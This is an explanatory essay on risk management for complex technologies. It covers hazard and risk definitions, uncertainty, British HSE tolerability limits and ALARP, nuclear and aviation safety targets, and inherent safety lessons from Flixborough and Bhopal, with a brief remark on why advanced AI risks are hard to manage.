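# Risk in complex technologies: acceptable levels, mitigation, and learning by trial rather than theory

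## What risk management is and why complexity makes it hard

Risk management means identifying how an activity could cause harm, judging how likely and how serious that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Chemical plants, railways, airlines, drug makers and the governments that license them all practise it. Almost every useful technology carries some danger, so the aim is to get the technology's benefits while keeping the harm below a level that someone has considered and is prepared to defend.

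The method works best where engineers understand the equipment and have decades of records on similar equipment. With a new technology, or one whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully trace, engineers can still estimate the risk, but they have much weaker reasons to believe the estimate.

### Hazard, risk and mitigation

A steel tank at a chemical works holds chlorine under pressure. The chlorine is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The pressure is another, because a rupture could release the energy stored in the tank. *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that large pressure vessels contain a great deal of energy. *Risk* is the chance of a specified harm over a specified exposure, together with the severity of that harm. One risk from this tank is the chance that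 it bursts within a year and the gas kills someone in the next street. This risk depends on the thickness of the steel, the quality of the inspections and the distance to the nearest house, but the hazard is the same wherever the tank stands.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses an ocean crossing to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is the hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. This formula is no use for calculation, but it shows that more safeguards reduce the risk without ever bringing it to zero.

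*Mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A relief valve makes a burst less likely by venting excess pressure, and an evacuation plan reduces the number of deaths if a burst happens. Which measures come to mind depends partly on how people describe the hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) prefers to treat the storage of a flammable substance as the hazard, although one could argue that the true hazard is its flammability. Starting from the storage makes the practical remedies easier to see: not storing the substance, storing less of it, switching to a safer one, or building a better store.

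HSE ranks avoiding the hazard first among the ways to manage risk. For tanks smaller than 450 cubic metres, HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) gives a catastrophic failure rate of 16 in a million per tank per year with flammable contents, and 8 in a million with non-flammable contents. Switching to a non-flammable liquid therefore halves the expected number of ruptures, and those that still happen do not feed a fire. The risk left after mitigation is the *residual risk*. Here it is the remaining 8 in a million chance of rupture per tank per year, together with whatever harm the new liquid can do.

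Kaplan and Garrick define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list, and each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. For a large unpressurised tank of flammable liquid, the HSE figures would provide the probabilities for three lines: sudden total failure (5 in a million per year), a hole between half a metre and a metre across (1 in 10,000) and a hole of 15 to 30 centimetres (1 in 400). The analyst then has to fill in the damage for each. Kaplan and Garrick advise against multiplying probability by damage and reporting the product. An accident that kills one person every ten years and one that kills a thousand people every ten thousand years both average one death a decade, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same problem.

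### The cycle

Textbooks and regulators divide the process into different numbers of stages, but the order hardly varies. The first step is to identify hazards. For the chlorine tank, engineers would list corrosion, overfilling, a collision with a lorry, and perhaps a mistake in the original design, which HSE says is one way the pressure on a vessel can exceed what its design code allows. HSE expects companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake belongs on the list depends on how bad the consequences would be.

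The analyst next estimates the risk, as a number or a word. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, from qualitative assessment, which yields adjectives such as "small". The analyst then compares the estimate with an *accepted risk level*, the level at which a decision-maker lets the activity go ahead. Sometimes a regulator has published that level as a figure, but often the analyst can only infer it from what the decision-maker allows. Kaplan and Garrick add that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people take a risk for its benefit, and that even then it makes no sense to take it if the same benefit is available more safely.

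If the risk is too high, the operator reduces it and estimates again. Once the activity is running, someone has to check whether the protections work and whether conditions have changed, and revise the assessment when they have. A tank may corrode, or a developer may build houses on the fields next to a site. So HSE wants operators to keep monitoring their controls even where the residual risk is so low that further spending would be out of all proportion to the gain.

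Pinner Fair, a street fair in north-west London, illustrates the whole risk management cycle, carried out without calculating probabilities. The fair dates from 1337 and draws about 50,000 people into narrow streets, alongside fairground rides that have grown larger. In 1993, HSE staff watched the showmen set up the fair, run it and take it down. They identified hazards such as overcrowding and the dismantling of rides while crowds were still present, compared the arrangements with good practice at similar events, and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The local authority, the emergency services and the showmen's guild agreed on changes to layout and organisation. HSE returned in 1994 and found significant improvements. The method suited the fair because the hazards were easy to see and HSE could check the changes at the next year's fair.

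### Chance and lack of knowledge

An estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Some things, such as wind gusts and batches of steel, vary by chance. Engineers call this *aleatory* uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so people can reduce it by learning more. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) use a small calculation in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* to show what happens when both are present.

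A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Suppose that strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, that load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and that both are normally distributed and vary independently. The margin, which is strength minus load, then averages 30 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. The structure fails if the margin falls below zero, which is about 2.8 standard deviations below its average. The probability of that is 0.0027, or roughly 1 in 370. So far the only uncertainty is the chance variation in strength and load, so the result is a single probability.

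But the figure of 50 may have come from tests on only a few samples. If the true average strength could be between 45 and 55, the same formula gives a failure probability between about 1 in 100 and about 1 in 1,700. The structure is the same, but the analyst has now admitted to not knowing its strength exactly. Li and colleagues complain that engineers still often mix this kind of doubt with chance variation in a single figure.

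Kaplan and Garrick separate chance from knowledge by using *frequency* for how often something would happen in many repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of belief. An engineer can then say that she is 90% confident that tanks of this type rupture no more than once in 100,000 years of operation. The rupture rate is a frequency, and the 90% is a probability, which can change as she learns more even if the tanks stay the same.

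The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that it depends on the modeller, because uncertainty counts as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it. For example, variation in wall thickness between tanks looks like chance until someone measures the particular tank in question.

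### Doubtful inputs and doubtful models

Lack of knowledge can affect different parts of a risk analysis, and for complex technologies, which part it affects matters more than the division between chance and ignorance. Often the inputs to the calculation are uncertain. HSE's failure-rate guide describes the lack of suitable industry data as the greatest difficulty in assigning rates, and specialists fill the gaps by judgement. Data are scarce because catastrophic failures are rare. At 5 per million tank-years, an industry with a thousand tanks would expect one in two centuries. One 1991 study listed in the guide gives catastrophic failure rates from 8.8 in a thousand down to 1 in ten million per tank per year, an 88,000-fold range. Some of the spread must come from real differences, since the study covered refrigerated tanks as well as general-purpose ones, but an analyst who picked a value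 from that range could reach almost any conclusion.

Uncertainty about inputs is relatively easy to examine. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies each input in turn to see how much the result changes. The analyst then spends money on estimating more precisely the inputs that change it most.

*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the calculation itself represents what happens. HSE illustrates it with a crack in the wall of a pressure vessel. To predict when the vessel will fail, engineers need a model of how the material and its stress history affect the crack's growth. They can build that model in many ways, each with assumptions open to question. Varying the inputs does not settle which model is right, because every run repeats the same assumptions. The strength-and-load calculation has the same weakness because it treats strength and load as independent. A fire beside the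 chlorine tank would both weaken the steel and raise the pressure by heating the contents, so the formula would be wrong even if all four inputs were known exactly.

HSE's safeguards are peer review and openness to rival hypotheses. It concedes that in the hardest cases nobody can test the hypotheses against each other, so confidence depends on how one chooses the experts and manages their biases.

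A model can also omit an entire way that a system could fail. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said that putting his hand in his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Looking back on quantitative risk analysis, Garrick identified incompleteness as the main criticism of it, including in nuclear power, which is often considered the most mature field.

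The 1981 paper offers two replies to this objection. The analyst can add an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimate its probability from the fact that none of them has happened yet. Any alternative to the reactor will also have unlisted accidents, so an incomplete list does not by itself count against the reactor. Both replies have some merit, but an accident-free record is good evidence only when it is long, and a new technology has a short one. The lists are also unlikely to be equally incomplete, because a technology that has been widely used for fifty years has had much more time to reveal unexpected accidents than one introduced last year.

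### Complicated machines and complex systems

A jet engine has thousands of parts, but it is complicated rather than complex. Its boundaries are clear and its causes have stable effects, so engineers can study the parts separately and put the results together. In a *complex system*, the behaviour depends on interactions too numerous or changeable to derive from the parts. *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, by Judge, Elahi and colleagues, adds that the boundaries of such a system are porous and that its elements, often people and organisations, adapt to one another. One of its examples is the power cut that followed a lightning strike in England in August 2019, which affected over a million users and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. No single component explains the power cut. Two major power stations shut down, but the combined loss from many small generators on the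 local networks may have been larger, and the operating practices dated largely from a time when a few big stations supplied the country. Judge and colleagues do not treat the distinction between complicated and complex as absolute, and the chlorine tank suggests why. The tank alone is complicated at most, but together with its operators, its suppliers, a cost-cutting programme and a growing town, it is part of a complex system.

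Complexity makes each kind of ignorance worse. Hazards are harder to list, models are harder to check, and records go out of date as the system changes. Judge and colleagues write that the established methods depend on someone being able to see or imagine the uncertainties.

### What a decision can rest on

This leaves a practical question. If nobody can trust the estimate, what should a decision to proceed rest on?

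Refusing a technology until someone proves it safe means refusing it forever, because such proof is impossible. *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark, 1980) compares the demand for proof to the witch trials, in which no evidence could establish that the accused was innocent. A chemical that passes one test can always be tested again with a more sensitive method, a heavier dose, or another species of animal. The comparison is unfair to toxicologists, who do sometimes stop testing, but a rule that forbids whatever might be harmful would still forbid everything.

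Regulators can make decisions without a trustworthy probability. When HSE has good reason to suspect serious harm but cannot estimate it, it constructs a credible bad scenario and regulates as if it were true. For example, a chemical suspected of causing cancer falls under the same strict controls as one that does. HSE also says it would not license a Chernobyl-type reactor, because under certain conditions boiling in the cooling water speeds up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and so more boiling. That judgement rests on a physical property of the design, not on an estimated accident frequency. Both approaches work only if somebody has already noticed the danger.

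Clark himself goes further, arguing that robustness to the unknown matters more than finding the optimal policy, and that societies cope with the unknown through flexible institutions and the freedom to experiment. Applied to a technology, this means using it on a small scale, watching closely, and correcting what goes wrong before extending it. This approach relies less on theory, but it works only if errors appear in time to be corrected and are small enough to survive.

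The risks of advanced AI are hard to manage. Developers train these systems on data instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to calculate how a system will fail. New versions replace old ones before a long safety record can build up. A single model can reach millions of people at once, who use it in ways its developer never tested and change their behaviour in response to it. Developers already learn from tests and incidents, but a trial is safe only while its harm stays within bounds. If a system can act in the world or help people build weapons, some errors may be impossible to correct.

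## How much risk is accepted, and on what grounds

Anyone who licenses a chemical works, or allows a limited trial of a new technology, has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An analyst may estimate that a tank will burst once in 100,000 years, but whether a town should accept that risk also depends on what the tank is for, what it would cost to make it safer, who lives nearby and whether they had any say. Regulators in several industries have nonetheless published figures for acceptable risk. These look more scientific than they are, because most began as a judgement about one industry or even one site.

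### Acceptable, tolerable and endured

HSE sorts risks into three regions. A *broadly acceptable* risk is one that people treat as trivial in daily life, and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. A *tolerable* risk is one that people live with for a benefit, such as a job or an electricity supply, provided someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. An *unacceptable* risk is too high whatever the benefit. HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator can make it safer or there is an exceptional reason to continue it, as when firefighters enter a burning building to save a life.

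People also live with risks that nobody has judged. A family may live beside the chlorine tank because they have never heard of it, or because they cannot sell the house. They *endure* the risk rather than tolerate it, but an observer would see the family stay in either case. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk comes from this ambiguity.

The size of a risk does not always determine which region it falls in. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical death rate in such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. But when the government consulted the public, people wanted adventure centres licensed too, and licensing was introduced in 1996. HSE calls this kind of reaction *societal concern*, and it can outweigh a low average risk.

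### What people do and what they say

One way to find an acceptable level of risk is to study what people already accept. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, distinguish this approach, which relies on recorded statistics, from psychological surveys, which ask people directly. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, published the best-known attempt at the statistical approach in *Science* in 1969. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit as either the money participants spent on an activity or the money it added to their income.

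Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk when it is voluntary, as in skiing or private flying, than when it is involuntary, as with electric power. He also found that accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. He calculated that conventional power stations caused four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of capacity, and he used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear power.

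Risk can reasonably be measured per hour or per year, but Starr's ratio of 1,000 is per hour, and a regulator who used it to set an annual limit would be making a mistake. Suppose skiing carries a one in a million chance of death per hour, and a power station exposes its neighbours to one thousandth of that. Someone who skis for 50 hours a year runs an annual risk of 50 in a million. A neighbour is exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year and runs a risk of about 9 in a million, so the skier's annual risk is only about six times as high.

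More fundamentally, Starr's statistics do not show whether people accepted a risk or merely endured it. Smokers in the 1940s did not know what cigarettes would do to them, so their smoking is weak evidence of how much risk they were willing to run.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included smoking, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged the benefits and risks of each item. They also said whether its present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They then rated the risks on nine qualities, including whether people took them voluntarily, whether scientists understood them and how much dread they aroused.

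The answers undermined Starr's assumption of a satisfactory balance. Participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and they saw little relation between an activity's present risk and its benefit. They did, however, say that higher risks would be acceptable for more beneficial activities. Voluntariness mattered, but so did familiarity, control and dread. Almost 40 years later, researchers gave a lightly modified version of the survey to a more diverse group of Americans, who ranked the risks in nearly the same order. Two underlying factors, dread and uncertainty, still explained most of the ranking, and dread had become more important.

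Surveys also have a weakness, because respondents can say "ten times safer" without having to pay for the improvement. They might settle for less if they did. A sample of 76 members of a civic organisation is also a poor basis for national policy, even if the later study makes their answers look less unusual. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology and political science and questioned whether anyone could identify a single "socially acceptable" threshold. The evidence from both methods supports their doubt, though it does show that people care about more than the expected number of deaths.

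### Costs and comparisons

Cost-benefit analysis avoids the search for a threshold. It compares the costs and benefits of a safety measure in money, so someone must put a price on preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, adapted from the transport department's figure for appraising new roads. The figure reflects the value of small reductions in risk for many people, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death among them on average. HSE considers higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse.

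Cost-benefit analysis makes trade-offs visible and discourages spending heavily on one hazard while neglecting a cheaper remedy for another. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so it could justify leaving a small group of workers in great danger if protecting them were expensive enough. HSE therefore combines it with a limit that applies to everybody, on the ground that each person has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice, but it does not insist on the best available technology everywhere, since that would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

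Regulators have set many of their limits by comparison with existing risks. HSE compares a risk of one in a million per year with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. It also notes that using mains electricity carries a risk of around one in a million. Such comparisons help people grasp small numbers, but they do not justify a new risk by themselves. The background risk includes cancer and old age, which people never agreed to. Small risks also add up, so a thousand hazards at one in a million each would give a person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying every year.

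### The British limits

HSE published the following figures in 2001. They cover only the risk of death, and HSE describes them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

| Who or what is at risk | Chance per year | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| One member of the public, from a risk imposed in society's wider interest | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
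| One worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of broadly acceptable risk |
| 50 or more people, in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |

The figures for individuals come from nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the idea arose in the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations, and HSE later extended the framework to all industries. HSE cautioned in its document for nuclear stations that other industries need not have exactly the same limits.

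A worker at the limit of 1 in 1,000 per year would have about a 4% chance of dying in an accident at work over 40 years, which few people today would call safe. HSE set the limit with the hardest activities to control in mind, and says it is rarely a constraint in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. For the public, HSE simply divided the limit by ten, to 1 in 10,000 per year.

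The limit for accidents killing 50 or more has a more political origin. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had a cluster of industrial installations close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger and, after improvements, ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgement, but warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Even for chemical sites, the limit is less strict than it may seem, because a country with 100 sites exactly at the limit could expect such an accident about once in 50 years.

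To apply the criterion, an analyst draws a *frequency-number curve*, or FN-curve, which plots the frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N. Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 5 people, once in 1,000 years; one that kills 60, once in 10,000 years; and one that kills 200, once in 50,000 years. The analyst adds the frequencies of the last two to get the frequency of accidents killing at least 50, which is 1 in 8,300 per year, so the site passes. If the accident killing 60 were twice as likely, the total would be 1 in 4,500 per year and the site would fail.

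The difference would barely show in individual risk. With 10,000 people living around the site, the average risk would rise from about 1.5 to 2.1 in a million per year, both close to the broadly acceptable level. *Societal risk*, the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once, therefore needs its own limit.

The 50-death criterion fixes only one point on the curve, so the analyst still has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as accidents get larger. A common choice is one tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths, which would allow an accident killing 500 once in 50,000 years. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for industrial sites, with one hundredth of the frequency for ten times the deaths. The steeper line treats one large disaster as much worse than several small accidents with the same total deaths, and whether to do so cannot be settled mathematically.

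HSE has not revised these limits. In June 2025 it said it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the framework. Some practitioners think the problem lies in how the figures are used. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that companies often misread the targets. One easy mistake is to treat a risk below the upper limit as good enough, when in the tolerable region the operator must still look for reasonable improvements.

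### Reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals define the permitted risk as a fraction of the risks Americans already run. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

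At the time, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to 1 in 2 million per year. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, which made the second goal 1 in 500,000. Both are close to Britain's figure for broadly acceptable risk, but they guide the regulator's decisions and are not legal limits on each plant. Oddly, because the goals are tied to other risks, reactors could become more dangerous and still meet the goals if American roads became more dangerous.

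The two goals were still in force, unchanged, in early 2025. Since then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a US executive order on reforming the commission has signalled a move away from the standard model of radiation harm, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Changing that model would alter a plant's calculated cancer risk even if the goal stayed the same.

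In civil aviation, the familiar limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single *failure condition* that would probably destroy the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the overall risk of a crash. According to the guidance on certifying large aircraft, serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about one in ten of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which left one in a billion for each.

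The assumption of 100 conditions was openly arbitrary. The total risk matters more to passengers. If a world fleet flew 50 million hours a year and every aircraft only just met the target for each of the 100 conditions, five aircraft a year would crash because of system failures. No practical test programme could directly observe a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration revised its rule on system safety in 2024 but kept the requirement that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", which it equates with this rate in its guidance.

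### "As low as reasonably practicable"

A British operator whose risk is below the upper limit still has to reduce it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when an unsupported stretch of underground road gave way, and the court had to decide whether the Coal Board should have shored it up.

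The judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

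The judgment gave no number for gross disproportion, and HSE says the courts have offered little guidance since, though it quotes a judge's remark that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The think tank Policy Exchange says in its *Fingleton Review Comment* that nuclear builders apply a ratio of 10 to 1 for some aspects of a plant and 2 to 1 for others.

In this example of the chlorine tank, all figures except HSE's £1 million are invented. Suppose a large release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten people on average. The expected toll is then 0.001 deaths per year. If the most exposed neighbour would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying in a release, that person's risk of death from the tank is 1 in 100,000 per year. This is in the tolerable region, so the operator has to consider improvements.

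An automatic shut-off valve would cost £100,000, last 25 years and prevent nine releases out of ten:

- Deaths averted: 0.0009 per year × 25 years = 0.0225
- Value of the deaths averted: 0.0225 × £1 million = £22,500
- Ratio of cost to benefit: £100,000 ÷ £22,500 = 4.4

A plain cost-benefit test would reject the valve. With a disproportion factor of 10, however, the operator must spend up to £225,000, so the valve is compulsory. With a factor of 2, the limit would be £45,000 and the operator could refuse. A factor of 10 seems right here because a release could kill many people at once, and *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, includes societal as well as individual risk in the test.

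Suppose an inspector then proposes a sealed building around the tank for £2 million. The valve has already removed most of the risk, leaving 0.0025 expected deaths over 25 years, and preventing them is valued at £2,500. Even if the building eliminated this risk, it would cost 800 times the benefit, so the operator can decline the proposal on any plausible factor.

The calculation leaves out injuries, the cost of evacuations and any discounting of future benefits, and a tenfold error in the release frequency could reverse the conclusion about the valve. In practice the operator might never reach this calculation, because HSE first expects companies to follow recognised good practice, whatever the risk estimate. If well-run chlorine works normally have automatic valves, this one needs a valve too. Lack of money does not excuse a company either. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office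 for Nuclear Regulation, explains in its guide to the principle that it disregards whether an operator can afford a measure.

### A dispute over the nuclear targets

ALARP has no fixed stopping point, so efforts to reduce risk can continue long after the gains have become tiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up to review nuclear regulation, calls this a ratchet. Its main example is the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give to someone outside it.

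Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv). On the standard model, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of fatal cancer. The legal limit for workers, 20 mSv per year, therefore corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's upper limit. The public limit of 1 mSv corresponds to 1 in 20,000. ONR also has a lower target of 0.02 mSv per year, below which its inspectors stop pressing for further reductions. ONR derived this target from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million. A transatlantic flight delivers four times that dose, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural and medical sources.

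The Taskforce concludes that the target is far too strict. The comparison with natural radiation does not prove this, because people live with natural radiation without having chosen it. The same model puts the risk from 2.7 mSv a year at about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public. Either background radiation is more dangerous than regulators would allow an industry to be, or the model overstates the harm of low doses. The Taskforce reports that some critics believe the model does overstate the harm, while the main international radiation body still supports its use.

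The evidence of a ratchet is stronger. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm per dose had not changed significantly. During the British assessment of one Japanese reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the one for the public, the filters lowered a person's annual risk by about 1 in 200 million. The Taskforce found that companies and inspectors treat the lower targets as goals to reach, although defenders say the targets only guide inspectors on when to stop.

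The Taskforce wants ministers to define tolerable nuclear risk themselves, and to presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The government has promised an expert panel on tolerability and a legislative definition of "grossly disproportionate", according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. That definition could matter outside the nuclear industry because the disproportion test is part of general safety law, as the lawyer Lloyd Nail notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025). Nail adds that Britain's highest court examined the test in 2011.

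*Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue. ONR is also rewriting the principles that contain its numerical targets and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026). So HSE's general limits stand, but the way they are translated into nuclear targets may soon change.

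### Options, averages and consent

In 1981 Fischhoff and several colleagues made a more basic criticism of the search for an acceptable level of risk. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept options, each with some risk, cost and benefit. A patient may agree to an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death if her disease is likely to kill her, but she would refuse an operation a hundred times safer if a pill worked just as well.

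HSE's own practice supports the argument. When a developer proposes new housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against it if the residents' risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, a limit ten times stricter than the one for the general public. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, whereas making an existing plant safer for its existing neighbours can cost a great deal. The alternatives differ between the two cases, even though the danger to a resident could be the same.

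A regulator could reply that it oversees thousands of sites and cannot reopen the choice of technology at each one. A fixed limit is quick to apply and treats people alike, and below it the ALARP test does compare options, such as a valve or a sealed building. This is a fair defence of limits as a filter, but the ALARP comparison is narrow. HSE, for example, cannot consider whether the money for a railway safety measure would save more lives in the health service.

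In the nuclear dispute, both sides complain about this narrowness. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce points out that regulators deciding on a reactor cannot count the harm from the gas that the country would burn without it. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, who oppose the reforms, object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government plays down the safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. A risk limit cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what else the country could do.

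Averages can also hide the people who bear most of the harm. In the late 1990s the annual risk of death from gas in the home, averaged over Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But HSE was concerned about tenants, often young, whose landlords skipped safety checks on gas heaters. If 1% of the population lived in such homes and suffered half of the deaths, their risk would be about 1 in 30,000, or 50 times the average.

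Analysts can correct for this by calculating the risk to the most exposed group. Britain's rule on where to build reactors makes a similar correction for where people live. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains that the test divides the land around a site into twelve slices and gives more weight to people who live closer to the reactor. The weighted population must stay below a benchmark in every slice as well as in the full circle, so empty countryside on one side cannot compensate for a crowded town on the other. Corrections like these depend on someone knowing who the vulnerable people are, and a rule based on distance would not have found the tenants with bad heaters.

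Even when risk is distributed fairly, the people who bear it may not have consented to it. The usual reason for allowing workers ten times the risk of the public is that workers choose their jobs and are paid. This argument is persuasive for a well-paid diver but much less so for someone in a town with one employer. People who live near a plant have usually not chosen its risks, and many of them benefit from the plant no more than people a hundred miles away.

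If every neighbour had to agree, any one of them could block a railway, hospital incinerator or power line, even one that would save lives overall. So democracies rely instead on collective consent, through elections, public inquiries and parliamentary debate. HSE may treat a risk as unacceptable if society rejects it, even when specialists consider it well controlled. Collective consent is better than none, but most of the members of parliament who discussed Canvey Island did not live there, and people not yet born, who may inherit the waste or the damage, cannot vote.

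## How engineers reduce risk, and what each method assumes

The ALARP rule determines when a British operator may stop reducing a risk, but not how to reduce it. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) list 24 methods for doing so and sort them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, designs that fail safely, and procedures. They argue that these methods are easier to understand if we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The distinction matters most for complex technologies, because only some methods protect against failures that nobody predicted.

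The CDC, the US public health agency, ranks ways to reduce workplace risk in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something safer, then add engineering controls such as guards and ventilation. Changes to working practices come next, and protective equipment comes last. The CDC prefers the options at the top because they need little effort from workers, whereas a respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly every time. The top options also tend to need less prediction, since engineers who remove a chlorine tank no longer have to work out how it might burst.

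### Eliminating the hazard

In 1974 the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, held a large quantity of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point. In March, staff found a crack in one of a row of reactors. They removed that reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe to keep production going. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody made a drawing of the new pipe or tested it under pressure, and the few calculations did not account for its bent shape. On 1 June the pipe ruptured, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room.

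The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* says the official inquiry blamed the pipe failure on a pressure surge in a badly supported pipe, while HSE's summary says a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew a lesson that holds in either case. Flixborough prompted his 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. Kletz asked whether plants needed such large stocks of dangerous material, whether a safer material would do, and whether the process could run at a lower temperature or pressure. Engineers now call this approach *inherent safety*.

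Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, agree that the poor engineering of the pipe was the main cause of the disaster, but note that the consequences would have been much less severe with less cyclohexane, a temperature below its boiling point, or a control room further from the plant. For these changes, the designers needed to know only that cyclohexane burns and might somehow escape. They did not need to foresee a badly supported pipe.

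The same reasoning applies to the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. The plant made the chemical only for use in a later step. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* argues that storing it was convenient but unnecessary. If the plant had used the chemical as it was produced, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated similar stocks.

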